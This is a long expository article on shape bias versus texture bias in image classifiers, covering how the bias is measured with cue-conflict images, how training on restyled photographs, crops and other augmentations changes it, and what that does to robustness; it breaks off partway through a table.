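# Shape bias in image classifiers: how it is measured, how training can induce it, and what it is good for

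## What shape bias is and how it is measured

An image classifier is a program that assigns a label, such as "cat" or "truck", to a picture. It has a shape bias if it tends to label objects by their outline and form, and a texture bias if it tends to label them by their surface pattern, such as fur, scales or brushed metal. In ordinary photographs both cues usually point to the same label, since a cat has the shape and the fur of a cat. Researchers therefore can't tell from accuracy on these photographs which cue a classifier relies on, so they make pictures in which the cues conflict and count how often the label matches each one. People go by shape almost every time, while most neural networks trained on photographs go by texture.

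The term "shape bias" comes from developmental psychology. In 1988 Barbara Landau, Linda Smith and Susan Jones showed preschool children an unfamiliar object, in one case a roughly U-shaped piece of wood, and called it "a dax". They then asked the children which other objects, differing from the first in shape, size or material, were also daxes. A Macmillan textbook figure adapted from the study shows that the children mostly extended the word to the object of the same shape, even when its surface texture or size was different. Later studies with the same task, reviewed in *Competition Between Object Topology and Surface Features*, found that children also give colour less weight than shape.

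The bias grows with age. Infants of 12 to 18 months do not yet attend to shape very systematically when naming things, and Pereira and Smith place the increase between 18 and 30 months. Adults show the bias more strongly than children do.

### Putting the question to a network

Most networks in this literature learn from ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million training photographs, each with one of 1,000 labels. Many of the labels are fine-grained, with separate classes for tabby and Siamese cats and for many dog breeds. Training gradually adjusts the network's weights until its output for each photograph comes close to the label.

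A convolutional network slides small filters across the image, and each filter produces a map of how strongly its pattern occurs at each place. Each later layer runs new filters over the previous layer's maps, so deeper layers respond to larger regions of the image. ResNet-50, which has 50 layers, is the standard example and usual baseline. A vision transformer instead cuts the image into square patches, often 16 pixels on a side, and combines information across all of them, starting in the first layer.

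A network's features are the values that one of its layers computes from an image. (Properties of the object itself, such as its colour or outline, are cues.) To test what the features contain, researchers freeze the network and train a linear classifier, called a linear probe, on them. If the probe can separate cats from trucks, a weighted sum of the features is enough to distinguish the two. In distillation, a second network, the student, is trained to reproduce the features or outputs of the first, the teacher. The outputs contain more information than a label does. For example, if the teacher gives a photograph 70% "husky" and 25% "malamute", the student can also learn that the two classes look alike.

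In *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks*, Ritter, Barrett and colleagues (2017) adapted the children's task for Inception, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. Each trial used three pictures: a probe object, a second object with the same shape in another colour, and a third with the same colour in another shape. They computed Inception's last-layer features for all three and gave the probe the label of the object whose features were closer to its own. The shape bias was the share of trials in which this was the shape match. It was 0.68 on 50 triples of stimuli from a child-development laboratory and 0.97 on 30 triples of web photographs.

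In the same study, Ritter and colleagues trained 15 copies of Inception that differed only in their random starting weights. All 15 reached nearly the same accuracy, but their shape bias on the laboratory stimuli varied, with a mean of 0.63 and a standard deviation of 0.05. Shape bias did not correlate significantly with accuracy.

In *Assessing Shape Bias Property of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hosseini, Xiao and colleagues (2018) tested networks on negatives, in which light pixels turn dark and dark pixels turn light but every edge stays in place. A small convolutional network trained on CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, correctly classified 79.7% of ordinary test images and 38.7% of their negatives. Adding negatives to the training set raised accuracy on negatives to 78.5%. They then trained a third network to give negatives the wrong labels, so that shape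 alone could no longer determine the class, and it still classified 75.4% of ordinary images correctly. The architecture was the same throughout, so how the networks used shape depended on the training data.

Neither study tested texture. In the 2017 triples, the shape match often shared more than an outline with the probe. One pair, for example, was a silver tuning fork and a black tuning fork. A network that relied on local surface detail could also score well on such a pair.

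### Setting shape against texture

There were already reasons to suspect that classifiers rely on texture. BagNets are variants of ResNet-50 whose features each draw on only a small square of the image, so they cannot use how distant parts are arranged. A BagNet limited to squares of 9 by 9 pixels still included the correct ImageNet label in its top five guesses for 70.0% of images, compared with 92.9% for the ordinary ResNet-50. Many ImageNet images can evidently be classified without analyzing the object as a whole.

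Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) give these figures in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* and also tested the question directly. They first removed the texture by turning photographs of objects into black silhouettes and edge drawings. People recognised the objects far better than networks did. But they point out that this is weak evidence about texture, because networks tend to do badly on any picture whose statistics differ from those of their training photographs, and a line drawing differs in almost every respect. A fairer test needed pictures with natural-looking surfaces in which shape and texture pointed to different objects.

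These cue-conflict images are made with style transfer, which uses the features of a convolutional network. The algorithm takes a content image, such as a cat, and a style image, such as a close-up of elephant skin, and adjusts the pixels of a new picture to match each in a different way. The new picture's deeper features come to resemble the cat's at each location, which preserves the cat's form. The correlations between its features, pooled over the whole picture, come to resemble those of the elephant skin. Pooling discards all information about location, so only the skin's surface pattern carries over. ResNet-50 gave the cat with elephant skin a 63.9% probability of being an "Indian elephant".

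For the full set, Geirhos and colleagues collected 160 photographs of single objects on white backgrounds and 48 photographs of textures, spread over 16 everyday categories: five animals (cat, dog, bird, bear and elephant), five vehicles (car, truck, bicycle, boat and airplane) and six household objects (chair, clock, bottle, knife, oven and keyboard). They defined texture as an image region whose statistics are the same throughout. An animal's coat fits this definition easily, but a single bottle does not, so they used a photograph of many bottles side by side. They defined shape as all the contours that describe an object's three-dimensional form, including those inside the silhouette. They made five images for each of the 256 pairings of a shape category with a texture category, or 1,280 images. The score excludes the 80 images in which the two categories are the same and uses the remaining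 1,200. They kept only source photographs that all four of their test networks classified correctly, to ensure that each network could recognize both the shape source and the texture source of every image.

Ten people took the same test. Each image appeared for a fraction of a second (300 milliseconds according to the main text and 200 according to the appendix, but only 200 fits the appendix's total time for a trial). Visual noise followed, to cut short further processing in the brain, and the observer then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. The instructions mentioned neither shape nor texture. The experimenters told another group to go by shape, and the results hardly changed. They told a third group to ignore shape and click on the texture, but even this group showed a substantial shape bias.

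As a control, Geirhos and colleagues also created conflicts between shape and texture without style transfer, by cutting textures out along the silhouettes of objects. People again classified the images by shape, and the networks' texture bias was weaker than on the style-transfer images. A network's score therefore depends partly on how the images are made, though Geirhos and colleagues considered the cut-outs harder to interpret because they separate the two cues less cleanly.

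### From 1,000 outputs to one score

A network trained on ImageNet gives probabilities for 1,000 classes, while the human observers chose among 16 categories, each shown as an icon. Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021), in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, explain how to convert the network's output into one of the 16 categories. WordNet, a dictionary that arranges nouns in a hierarchy, is used to assign 227 classes to the categories, and the other 773 are ignored. The probability of a category is the average of the probabilities of its classes, and the category with the highest average is the network's answer.

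The average is the right choice here because a sum would favour dogs, which have many classes in ImageNet. If the 1,000 classes are about equally common in training, the network's output for a class is proportional to the likelihood of the image given that class. The 16 categories are equally probable in the test, so the best answer is the category under which the image is likeliest. The likelihood under "dog" is the mean of the likelihoods under the various breeds, which is why the outputs are averaged.

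Each answer to a cue-conflict image then falls into one of three groups. It matches the shape, it matches the texture, or it matches neither. With S for the number of shape answers and T for the number of texture answers, the score is

shape bias = S / (S + T)

and the texture bias is one minus that. Answers that match neither cue drop out.

People scored 95.9% in the 2018 experiment. *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers* (Jaini, Clark and Geirhos, 2023) rounds this to 96% and gives a range of 92% to 99% for individual observers. ResNet-50 scored 22.1% in the original experiment and 21% in the later paper. It reached 81% after the 2018 team trained it on restyled photographs. Other convolutional networks of the time also favoured texture: VGG-16 scored 17.2%, GoogLeNet 31.2% and AlexNet 42.9%.

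A hypothetical example shows what the shape bias score leaves out. Suppose two models classify the 1,200 images, alongside a baseline that picks one of the 16 categories at random.

| | Shape answers | Texture answers | Other answers | Shape bias | Images on which it names the shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 150 | 550 | 500 | 21% | 12.5% |
| Model B | 60 | 17 | 1,123 | 78% | 5% |
| Random guesser (expected) | 75 | 75 | 1,050 | 50% | 6.25% |

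Model B has by far the highest score, but it names the shape less often than Model A or even the random guesser does. The score is a ratio between two kinds of answer, so it doesn't measure how often the model is right. It also becomes less reliable as the "other" column grows. Model B's 78% is based on 77 images, so its standard error is about 5 percentage points, compared with 1.5 for Model A.

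This matters in practice because some answers always fall in the "other" column. Geirhos and colleagues noted in 2018 that a substantial fraction of their images seemed hard for both people and networks to recognise, and they plotted the score alongside the share of answers that matched either cue. The summary table of Jaini and colleagues gives the score without that share. Readers need to know how many decisions a shape bias is a percentage of, and the score alone doesn't show this. There is also a separate dispute over whether the score captures the use of shape at all.

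### Seventeen sets of unfamiliar images

The score therefore needs to be read alongside another measure, usually accuracy. Clean accuracy is accuracy on undistorted test photographs from the same source as the training set. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, it is about 76%. Out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy is accuracy on images unlike the training set, and it depends heavily on which images are used.

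Most work on shape bias uses the datasets in model-vs-human, a software toolbox that Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues released in 2021. It contains 17 datasets, along with several people's answers for every image. Five of the datasets each apply a single manipulation, producing sketches, edge drawings, silhouettes, photographs repainted in the style of a painting, or cue-conflict images. The other twelve distort photographs, most of them in graded steps.

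Several of the twelve distortions are defined in terms of spatial frequency, which is how fast brightness changes across an image. One can write any picture as a sum of broad and narrow waves of brightness. Coarse form is mostly in the broad, low-frequency waves, and fine texture is mostly in the narrow, high-frequency ones. Low-pass filtering keeps the low frequencies, which blurs the picture. High-pass filtering keeps the high frequencies, which leaves thin edges and fine detail on a flat background. Phase noise shifts the waves relative to one another, and power equalisation gives all the pictures the same mix of wave strengths. The remaining distortions are loss of colour, false colours, low contrast, rotation, random pixel noise and three versions of the "eidolon" distortion, which displaces local parts of a picture much like rippled glass.

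The human data come from 90 observers who completed 85,120 trials in a darkened laboratory room, with calibrated monitors and a fixed viewing distance. Each of the twelve distortion sets had four observers, and the other five sets had between five and ten. These numbers are deliberately small, since psychophysicists often prefer a few people who each do a thousand careful trials to many online volunteers. Because several observers saw exactly the same images, researchers can compare a network with people on each image.

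Networks without class outputs need an extra step before they can be tested. Some networks in the 2021 comparison had learned their features from unlabeled images. For these, the experimenters trained a linear probe on ImageNet and tested the network and probe together.

OOD accuracy in the toolbox is the equally weighted average of accuracy on the 17 datasets. It excludes the easiest level of each graded distortion, which is barely out of distribution, and the levels at which human accuracy is below 20%. ResNet-50 scores 0.559. The gap between this score and its clean accuracy of 76% doesn't show how much accuracy it loses, because the OOD test has 16 categories and the clean test has 1,000.

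This average also partly overlaps with the shape bias. The cue-conflict images are one of the 17 datasets, and people score higher than networks on them, which is possible only if the shape category counts as correct. A network that switches from texture answers to shape answers on those images gains OOD accuracy by definition. The effect is at most one seventeenth of the total, but it shifts every comparison of the two measures in the same direction.

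The toolbox also reports error consistency, which measures how far two observers err on the same images. Raw agreement will not do for this. Two observers who are each right on 90% of the images, and whose errors have nothing to do with each other, will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Error consistency subtracts this expected agreement and rescales what is left:

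error consistency = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If the two observers actually agree on 91% of the images, the score is (0.91 − 0.82) / 0.18 = 0.5. A score of zero means the observers agree no more often than they would by chance, and a score of one means they get exactly the same images right and wrong. ResNet-50 and people score an average of 0.21 across the 17 datasets.

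The human figures depend on the viewing conditions. The 2021 observers saw each picture for only 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise mask, so that a network's single forward pass could be compared with the first such pass in the human brain. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that people might well do better with more time. *LAION-C* (2025), a newer benchmark for networks trained on web-scale image collections, builds on the same laboratory paradigm, with 19 observers and 16 categories. But it allowed 2.5 seconds of viewing and another 2 seconds to answer, so "human level" is a different standard on the two benchmarks.

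Whether a dataset is unfamiliar depends on what the network was trained on. The 17 datasets are unfamiliar to a network trained only on ImageNet. A training set of hundreds of millions of web images probably includes plenty of greyscale and low-contrast pictures, though Geirhos and colleagues think it unlikely that the one used for CLIP included many cue-conflict images or eidolons.

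## Training on restyled photographs

A network can label most ImageNet photographs from texture alone, so it can do well on them without learning anything harder. Geirhos and colleagues therefore built Stylized-ImageNet, a copy of ImageNet in which texture no longer predicts the label. The photographs and labels are the same, but each photograph looks repainted in the style of a randomly chosen picture.

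### How a photograph loses its texture

The repainting uses a fast form of style transfer called adaptive instance normalisation, or AdaIN. A convolutional network first turns both the photograph and the painting into feature maps. AdaIN then replaces two statistics of each of the photograph's maps, the mean (μ) and the standard deviation (σ), with those of the painting:

new map = σ(painting) × (old map − μ(photograph)) / σ(photograph) + μ(painting)

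A decoder network turns the new maps back into pixels. Each pattern is still strong or weak in the same places, so outlines mostly remain. Its overall strength now comes from the painting, so fur turns into brushstrokes.

Each photograph was restyled once, at full strength, using a painting drawn at random from a collection of 79,434, regardless of the photograph's label. One lemur might get thick oil strokes and another a pale wash, while a truck might get the same oil strokes as the first lemur. Across the training set, a given surface pattern therefore appears about equally often with every label, so detecting it doesn't help a network predict the label, but detecting the object's outline still does.

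AdaIN is fast enough to restyle all of ImageNet, unlike the slower algorithm used to make the cue-conflict images. Using different algorithms for training and testing was also meant to prevent a network from raising its shape bias just by adapting to the peculiarities of one algorithm. This safeguard is only partial, since both algorithms replace the statistics of a convolutional network's features. Wen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Does resistance to style-transfer equal Global Shape Bias?*, also question whether a network that resists style transfer necessarily has a bias towards global shape.

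### A task that small patches cannot solve

Geirhos and colleagues trained the small-patch BagNets on the restyled photographs to check whether any useful texture had survived the repainting. The figures again show how often the right label is among the network's top five guesses.

| Network | Trained and tested on ordinary images | Trained and tested on restyled images | Trained on ordinary, tested on restyled | Trained on restyled, tested on ordinary |
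|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.9% | 79.0% | 16.4% | 82.6% |
| BagNet, 33-pixel squares | 86.4% | 48.9% | 4.2% | 53.0% |
| BagNet, 17-pixel squares | 80.3% | 29.3% | 2.5% | 32.6% |
| BagNet, 9-pixel squares | 70.0% | 10.0% | 1.4% | 10.9% |

Moving from ordinary to restyled images lowers the accuracy of the full ResNet-50 by 14 points and that of the 9-pixel BagNet by 60. A network evidently has to combine information over longer distances to do well on the restyled set. Local information still helps, though. Five random guesses out of 1,000 classes would be right 0.5% of the time, and the 33-pixel BagNet reaches 48.9% with squares that each cover about 2% of the image. A square that size can hold a piece of contour, such as the tip of an ear.

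The last two columns show that training on ordinary photographs hardly prepares ResNet-50 for restyled ones, while training on restyled photographs carries over well to ordinary ones. Geirhos and colleagues take this as a sign that shape-based features generalise. The inference is a little weaker because all these networks started from weights already trained on ordinary ImageNet, which gave better results than starting from scratch. Sixty passes through the restyled set may have erased most of what the network had learned before, but the network that scored 82.6% had still been trained on ordinary photographs.

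### Three ways of using the restyled images

Geirhos and colleagues used the restyled images to train ResNet-50 in three ways. They trained one network on restyled images only, and a second on restyled and ordinary images combined, which doubled the size of the training set. For the third, they fine-tuned the second network on ordinary images, training it for another 60 passes at a lower learning rate. They called this third network Shape-ResNet.

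They tested each network in three ways besides the cue-conflict images. The first was clean accuracy, here counting only the network's best guess. The second was object detection, in which each network supplied features to a program that draws boxes around objects in the Pascal VOC 2007 photographs. The score, mAP50, credits a box if it overlaps enough with the true one. The third was robustness to corruptions, measured on ImageNet-C. Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich made this dataset by applying 15 kinds of noise, blur, weather and digital damage to ImageNet's test photographs. Its score is an error relative to AlexNet's, which counts as 100, so lower is better.

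The 2018 study reports a shape bias only for the network trained solely on restyled images. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured the shape bias of the other two networks in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, and the table uses their values for those two.

| Training images | Shape bias | Clean accuracy | Object detection (mAP50) | Corruption error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary only | 22% | 76.1% | 70.7 | 76.7 |
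| Restyled only | 81% | 60.2% | 70.6 | 77.3 |
| Restyled and ordinary | 37% | 74.6% | 74.0 | 69.3 |
| Restyled and ordinary, then fine-tuned on ordinary | 23% | 76.7% | 75.1 | 73.8 |

The table doesn't straightforwardly support the claim in the 2018 paper's title that "increasing shape bias improves accuracy and robustness". Training on restyled images alone produced by far the highest shape bias, but it lowered clean accuracy by 16 points, left object detection unchanged and made the corruption error slightly worse. Shape-ResNet has the best clean accuracy and detection, yet its shape bias is almost the same as the ordinary network's. The jointly trained network, whose shape bias is 37%, has the lowest corruption error. Geirhos and colleagues attribute the gain in detection to shape, since the true boxes follow the outlines of objects. If they are right, the cue-conflict score doesn't capture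 the kind of shape information that helps detection.

There is some evidence that Shape-ResNet remained better than the ordinary network at recognizing outlines after fine-tuning on ordinary photographs, even though it went back to classifying by texture when shape and texture disagreed. Kim and colleagues also tested the networks on white outlines against black, which contain no texture, and scored the rank of the correct label among each network's predictions: 1 for first place, 1/2 for second, and so on. The ordinary network averaged 0.56, Shape-ResNet 0.68 and the jointly trained network 0.73.

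Results for individual corruptions also varied widely around the average. Training on restyled images alone lowered the error for ten of the 15 corruptions, including all three kinds of pixel noise; for Gaussian noise the error fell from 79.8 to 71.2. But it raised the error sharply for defocus blur (from 74.7 to 88.8), zoom blur, brightness changes and JPEG compression, and slightly for motion blur. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that paintings contain a lot of fine detail, so a network trained on them comes to depend on sharp edges, which blurring removes. Joint training lowered the error for 13 corruptions and raised it marginally for the other two. Subsequent fine-tuning removed more than half of the average improvement.

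The network trained only on restyled images looks much stronger on a different test, in which Geirhos and colleagues had it sort images with graded noise, contrast loss, filtering and local warping into the 16 categories. It beat the ordinary network on almost every distortion except blurring and often came close to human accuracy, without having trained on any of the distortions. The smaller number of categories may explain much of the difference from the ImageNet-C results. ImageNet-C requires fine distinctions between dog breeds, where the loss of texture probably hurts most, while this test only requires broad ones such as telling a dog from a truck.

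Like ResNet-50, AlexNet and VGG-16 moved towards shape after training on Stylized-ImageNet. *How to augment your ViTs?* (2021) used random style transfer while training a small vision transformer and a ResNet-50, which gave both networks a higher shape bias than the other image alterations tested. Other researchers have since used networks trained on restyled images as teachers.

### Separating shape from style

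Restyling stops texture from predicting the label, but it also makes the training images far more varied. Training on varied, altered copies of photographs often makes a network more robust for reasons unrelated to shape, so the variety could explain the better results on corrupted images. In *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021) tried to separate the effect of shape bias from the effect of variety.

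They mainly used edge maps. An edge-detecting network traced the contours in each photograph, and a threshold then turned every pixel black or white. Edge maps have no texture and all look alike in style, so the researchers could use them to push a network towards using shape without varying the style. They could also add that variety back by restyling the edge maps with paintings.

The experiments used a ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, and 25,784 training photographs from 20 ImageNet classes. Most networks trained first on one kind of altered image, then on altered and ordinary images together. All ended with about 87% accuracy on clean images, so any difference on corrupted images isn't just due to general ability. In 100 of the cue-conflict images, both the shape and the texture category were among the 20 classes. The shape bias in the table is calculated from the counts beside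 it. The last column is average accuracy over the 15 corruptions, so higher is better here.

| Altered images used in training | Shape answers (of 100) | Texture answers (of 100) | Shape bias | Accuracy on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 39 | 22% | 64.7% |
| Restyled photographs | 34 | 2 | 94% | 77.6% |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 75% | 62.0% |
| Restyled edge maps | 55 | 6 | 90% | 71.8% |
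| Edge maps first, restyled photographs later | 62 | 5 | 93% | 71.6% |
| Restyled edge maps blended half and half with the photographs | 22 | 13 | 63% | 79.0% |

Mummadi and colleagues conclude that the variety of styles makes the classifier robust and that shape bias is "only a byproduct". They measure shape bias by the number of shape answers, which was higher after training with edge maps (46) than with restyled photographs (34). On the usual score, restyled photographs rank higher (94% against 75%), because training on them nearly eliminated texture answers. The claim that edge maps produce the stronger shape bias therefore depends on the measure, though a second test supports it. When they cut photographs into a 4 by 4 grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys the overall form but keeps the local texture, accuracy was 67.2% after ordinary training, 38.5% with restyled photographs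 and 34.1% with edge maps.

Their argument doesn't depend on that ranking, though. On either measure, training with edge maps gave the network a much stronger shape bias than ordinary training did, but its accuracy on corrupted images fell. The same happened with a ResNet-18 that used a different normalisation method, and with ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and MobileNetV2. A shape bias is therefore not enough to make a network robust to these corruptions.

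The blended images are weaker evidence for the opposite case, in which a network has the best accuracy on corrupted images but only a modest shape bias. Their lead over restyled photographs is 1.3 points, and in the other four networks they came out slightly behind. Their shape bias of 63% also isn't low compared with the ordinary network's 22%.

A comparison in the appendix isolates style better than anything in the main table. Mummadi and colleagues also trained DenseNet-121 and MobileNetV2 on photographs blended with plain edge maps, which differ from the other blend only in lacking the painted style. Accuracy on corrupted images was 65.0% with plain edges and 79.0% with restyled ones for DenseNet-121, and 60.3% and 70.0% for MobileNetV2. The restyled blend also increased shape bias, but training on edge maps alone increased it further and gave accuracies of only 60.2% and 56.0%, respectively.

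The first half of their conclusion, that varied styles bring robustness, is well supported, but the second half goes a bit further than the data. Edge maps look nothing like photographs, corrupted or not, and in the second stage of training the experimenters had to reduce the edge maps' weight to a hundredth to protect clean accuracy. Training on such images may do some harm, which could hide a small benefit from shape. Across the six conditions in the table, accuracy on corrupted images correlates at about 0.4 with the shape bias score and at about zero with the number of shape answers, but six points are too few to draw much from either figure. The earlier ResNet-50 results do point the same way as the conclusion, since corruption error was lowest at a shape bias of 37%, not 81%.

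The variety can also come from photographs. Mummadi and colleagues restyled photographs with other photographs from the same 20 classes, and this worked nearly as well as using paintings.

They also tested whether training on altered images teaches a network new features or mainly changes how it uses existing ones. They froze the ordinary network's filters and adjusted only the scale and offset that its normalisation layers apply to each feature map. Adjusting these on restyled photographs raised the number of shape answers from 63 to 130 on the 400 cue-conflict images whose shape category was among the 20 classes. Adjusting them on blurred photographs raised accuracy on blurred images from 43.0% to 77.3%. An ordinary network evidently already computes features that represent shape, and features that are robust to blur, but gives them little weight.

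### Giving credit for both cues

A random painting turns texture into a pure distraction, yet real texture is informative. A lemon and an orange have much the same outline. Li, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Shape-Texture Debiased Neural Network Training*, therefore restyled each training photograph with another training photograph. Both have labels, so the training target can include both:

target = γ × (label of the shape source) + (1 − γ) × (label of the texture source)

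They set γ to 0.8, so a chimpanzee with the surface of a lemon is labeled 80% chimpanzee and 20% lemon. The network learns to classify by shape alone when γ is 1 and by texture alone when it is 0. Changing γ changes only the labels, so networks can train on the same kind of images and differ only in how the labels weight shape and texture, a comparison that Stylized-ImageNet does not allow.

| Clean accuracy | Ordinary training | Ordinary training, twice as long | Shape label only | Both labels |
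|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.4% | 76.4% | 76.2% | 76.9% |
| ResNet-101 | 78.0% | 78.0% | 78.0% | 78.9% |
| ResNet-152 | 78.6% | 79.1% | 78.6% | 79.8% |

The gains are small but consistent, and larger for the larger networks. Any γ from 0.5 to 0.9 improved on ordinary training of ResNet-50. The restyled images double the amount of data per pass, so the column for longer training is a necessary comparison. Doubling the training of an ordinary ResNet-50 brought no gain, which also makes it less likely that Shape-ResNet's 0.6-point gain came from its extra training.

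Training with shape-only labels lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by only 0.2 points here, compared with 1.5 points for joint training on Stylized-ImageNet. The drop was probably smaller in part because Li and colleagues used separate normalisation layers for restyled and ordinary images, and tested with only the layers for ordinary images. They also restyled at half strength, so their images kept more of the original texture.

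Adding texture labels to shape labels did not make the network worse at recognizing shape. On ImageNet-Sketch, a set of drawings, ResNet-50 scored 23.8% after ordinary training, 27.9% with shape labels alone and 28.4% with both kinds of label. On photographs of materials, with the final layer retrained, the same three networks scored 74.6%, 73.3% and 75.8%. Training with texture labels alone gave the highest score on materials (79.2%) but barely improved the score on sketches (24.3%).

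Training with both labels also improved robustness. ResNet-50's corruption error fell from 75.0 to 67.5, and ResNet-152's fell from 67.2 to 58.9. ResNet-50's accuracy under an adversarial attack, which computes pixel changes designed to make the network misclassify an image, rose from 17.1% to 27.4%.

It is hard to say how much of this comes from balancing the cues, because on corrupted images Li and colleagues compared their network with ordinary training and other published methods, but not with the shape-labelled network alone. The closest comparison is with a combination of the shape-labelled and texture-labelled networks, whose corruption error of 68.6 was only 1.1 points worse than the balanced network's. This suggests that the restyled images account for most of the improvement, though combining two networks usually helps by itself. The balanced network was clearly better against the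 attack, with 27.4% to the combination's 20.4%. DeepAugment and AugMix, two augmentation methods that do not single out shape, together brought ResNet-50's corruption error down to 53.6. For corruptions, variety in the training images again seems to matter more than the choice of cue.

Two later comparisons of many networks also support a balance between shape and texture. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2024) found that clean accuracy fell steadily as shape bias rose. The networks that best withstood adversarial attacks had been trained on such attacks and had a shape bias of about 50%. Kim and colleagues compared 32 differently trained versions of ResNet-50 on images that contained only outlines or only texture. Versions with higher clean accuracy tended to do better on both. Neither comparison shows that balance causes higher accuracy.

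A network with a less balanced score can also be better at using both cues. Kim and colleagues measured a shape bias of 31% for Li and colleagues' network, which ranks the right label much higher than the ordinary network does on outlines (0.68 against 0.56) and about as high on textures (0.55 against 0.57). A ResNet-50 trained without restyling, but with heavy general augmentation that included blending pairs of photographs, had a shape bias of about 20% and did better on both outlines (0.83) and textures (0.67).

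## Training with crops, colour distortion, edge maps and adversarial images

Training on restyled images makes a network rely less on texture, but it doesn't explain why networks trained on ordinary photographs rely on texture more than shape. Convolution might pick up fine patterns more readily than outlines, or the bias might come from the photographs and how experimenters crop and alter them. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2020) tested both explanations in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* and found that the data matter more. They also gave a network a shape bias using only crops, blur, noise and colour changes.

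### Whether shape is harder to learn

Hermann and colleagues trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 on images in which shape and texture are unrelated, using either the shape or the texture as the label. If texture is easier to learn, the networks should need fewer images or fewer passes over the training data to learn the texture labels.

The cleanest test used Navon figures, which are large letters built from small copies of another letter, such as an H made of Ts. The large letter counts as the shape and the small one as the texture, so the two cues differ only in scale. Both networks learned the large letter at least as accurately as the small one, and AlexNet needed fewer images and less training to do so.

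The networks also learned shape from the cue-conflict images and from ImageNet-C, where the type of corruption served as the texture. These comparisons are harder to interpret because nobody knows how much of each cue survives in the images. *Supplementary Material for The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias* reports that people told to classify the cue-conflict images by texture were right on only 14.2% of them, compared with 6.25% for guessing. A BagNet limited to 17-pixel squares learned texture better than shape on both the cue-conflict images and the Navon figures, so predicting the shape labels seems to require combining distant parts of the image.

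In ordinary photographs, though, both cues predict the label, so a network can use either. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, studied which one networks learn, using computer-drawn images that combined ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours. In some training sets, two of these properties always went together, so either one determined the label. The networks mostly learned one of the two, colour rather than shape and shape rather than texture. Before any training, a linear probe could already read colour from the networks most easily, followed by shape and then texture.

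So when shape and texture are equally informative, these networks rely more on shape, the opposite of what they do on ImageNet. But the drawn shapes varied only in position and rotation, while a real dog's outline also changes with its posture. Hermann and Lampinen also found cases in which an easy feature suppressed a harder one that predicted the label better. Fur may suppress outlines in a similar way in photographs.

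### Information a network holds and information it uses

A network that classifies a cat with elephant skin as an elephant may still have computed the cat's shape. To test this, Hermann and colleagues used linear probes to decode either the shape or the texture of cue-conflict images from the features of ImageNet-trained networks.

Their ResNet-50 classified only 15.7% of these images by shape and 44.9% by texture. Yet a probe on its last convolutional layer identified the shape in 66.2% of cases and the texture in 80.9%. In AlexNet's convolutional layers, shape was easier to identify than texture (77.9% against 65.6%). The networks therefore contain much more information about shape than their classifications show.

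Hermann and colleagues suggest that the layers responsible for classification, near the output, remove some of the shape information. In ResNet-50, probes identify shape less accurately after the final pooling step, which averages each feature map over all positions and so discards where each pattern occurred. In AlexNet, probe accuracy on shape falls through the fully connected layers that follow the convolutional ones.

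A successful probe is weak evidence that a network has learned about shape. Hermann and Lampinen's probes identified both letters of a Navon figure more than 60% of the time from the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet with random weights, where chance was 4.3%. Training such a network to classify by one property made that property easier to decode and partly suppressed the others, though they could still be decoded above chance. Random filters evidently preserve much of the image, and a probe can use information that the network itself never uses.

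If a network already encodes shape information, training may only need to make the network rely on it more, as in Mummadi and colleagues' experiment with the normalisation layers.

### Why a tight crop favours texture

Researchers training a network on ImageNet usually show it a random rectangle from each photograph. The rectangle covers between 8% and 100% of the photograph's area, with every size equally likely, and is stretched to a standard size. About 46% of crops therefore cover less than half of the photograph, and about 18% cover less than a quarter.

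If a dog fills most of a photograph, one crop may contain its head and one ear, another its back legs, and a third only its flank, but all are labelled "dog". Almost every crop that includes part of the dog contains some fur, but only the larger crops contain the complete outline. Training strengthens features that reduce the error across all these crops, so it strengthens a feature that detects fur more consistently than one that needs the whole outline. The network then relies mostly on fur even when an image shows the complete dog.

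Hermann and colleagues tested this explanation by training the same networks on a fixed crop from the centre of each photograph.

| Network | Shape bias, random crops | Shape bias, centre crops | Clean accuracy, random crops | Clean accuracy, centre crops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 28.2% | 37.5% | 56.4% | 50.7% |
| VGG16 | 11.2% | 15.8% | 71.8% | 62.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 19.5% | 28.4% | 76.6% | 70.7% |
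| Inception-ResNet v2 | 23.1% | 27.9% | 80.3% | 77.3% |

Shape bias rose in all four networks, and so did the share of images on which they named the shape. A centre crop also gives the network less varied images, which probably explains the loss of accuracy and could affect shape bias too. But when Hermann and colleagues kept the crops random and raised their minimum area in steps from 8% to 64% of the image, shape bias again increased and clean accuracy again fell, so crop size itself seems to matter.

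Random cropping explains only part of the preference for texture, since all four networks still favoured texture after training on centre crops. Differences of a few percentage points in shape bias mean little here, because three ResNet-50s trained on centre crops with slightly different settings had shape biases of 25.2%, 25.9% and 28.4%. Software and training details can have a much larger effect. Geirhos and colleagues first reported 42.9% for an older implementation of AlexNet, but later measured 25.3% for one trained in PyTorch with random crops.

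### Colour distortion, blur and noise

Most photographs in large datasets show well-lit scenes, but people see objects in all kinds of light. Hermann and colleagues therefore asked whether more natural variation could increase shape bias, as restyling does. They trained ResNet-50 with one alteration at a time, applied to a random half of the images.

| Alteration | Shape bias, random crops | Clean accuracy, random crops | Shape bias, centre crops | Clean accuracy, centre crops |
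|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.5% | 76.6% | 25.2% | 69.7% |
| Rotation by a multiple of 90° | 19.4% | 75.7% | 19.1% | 70.7% |
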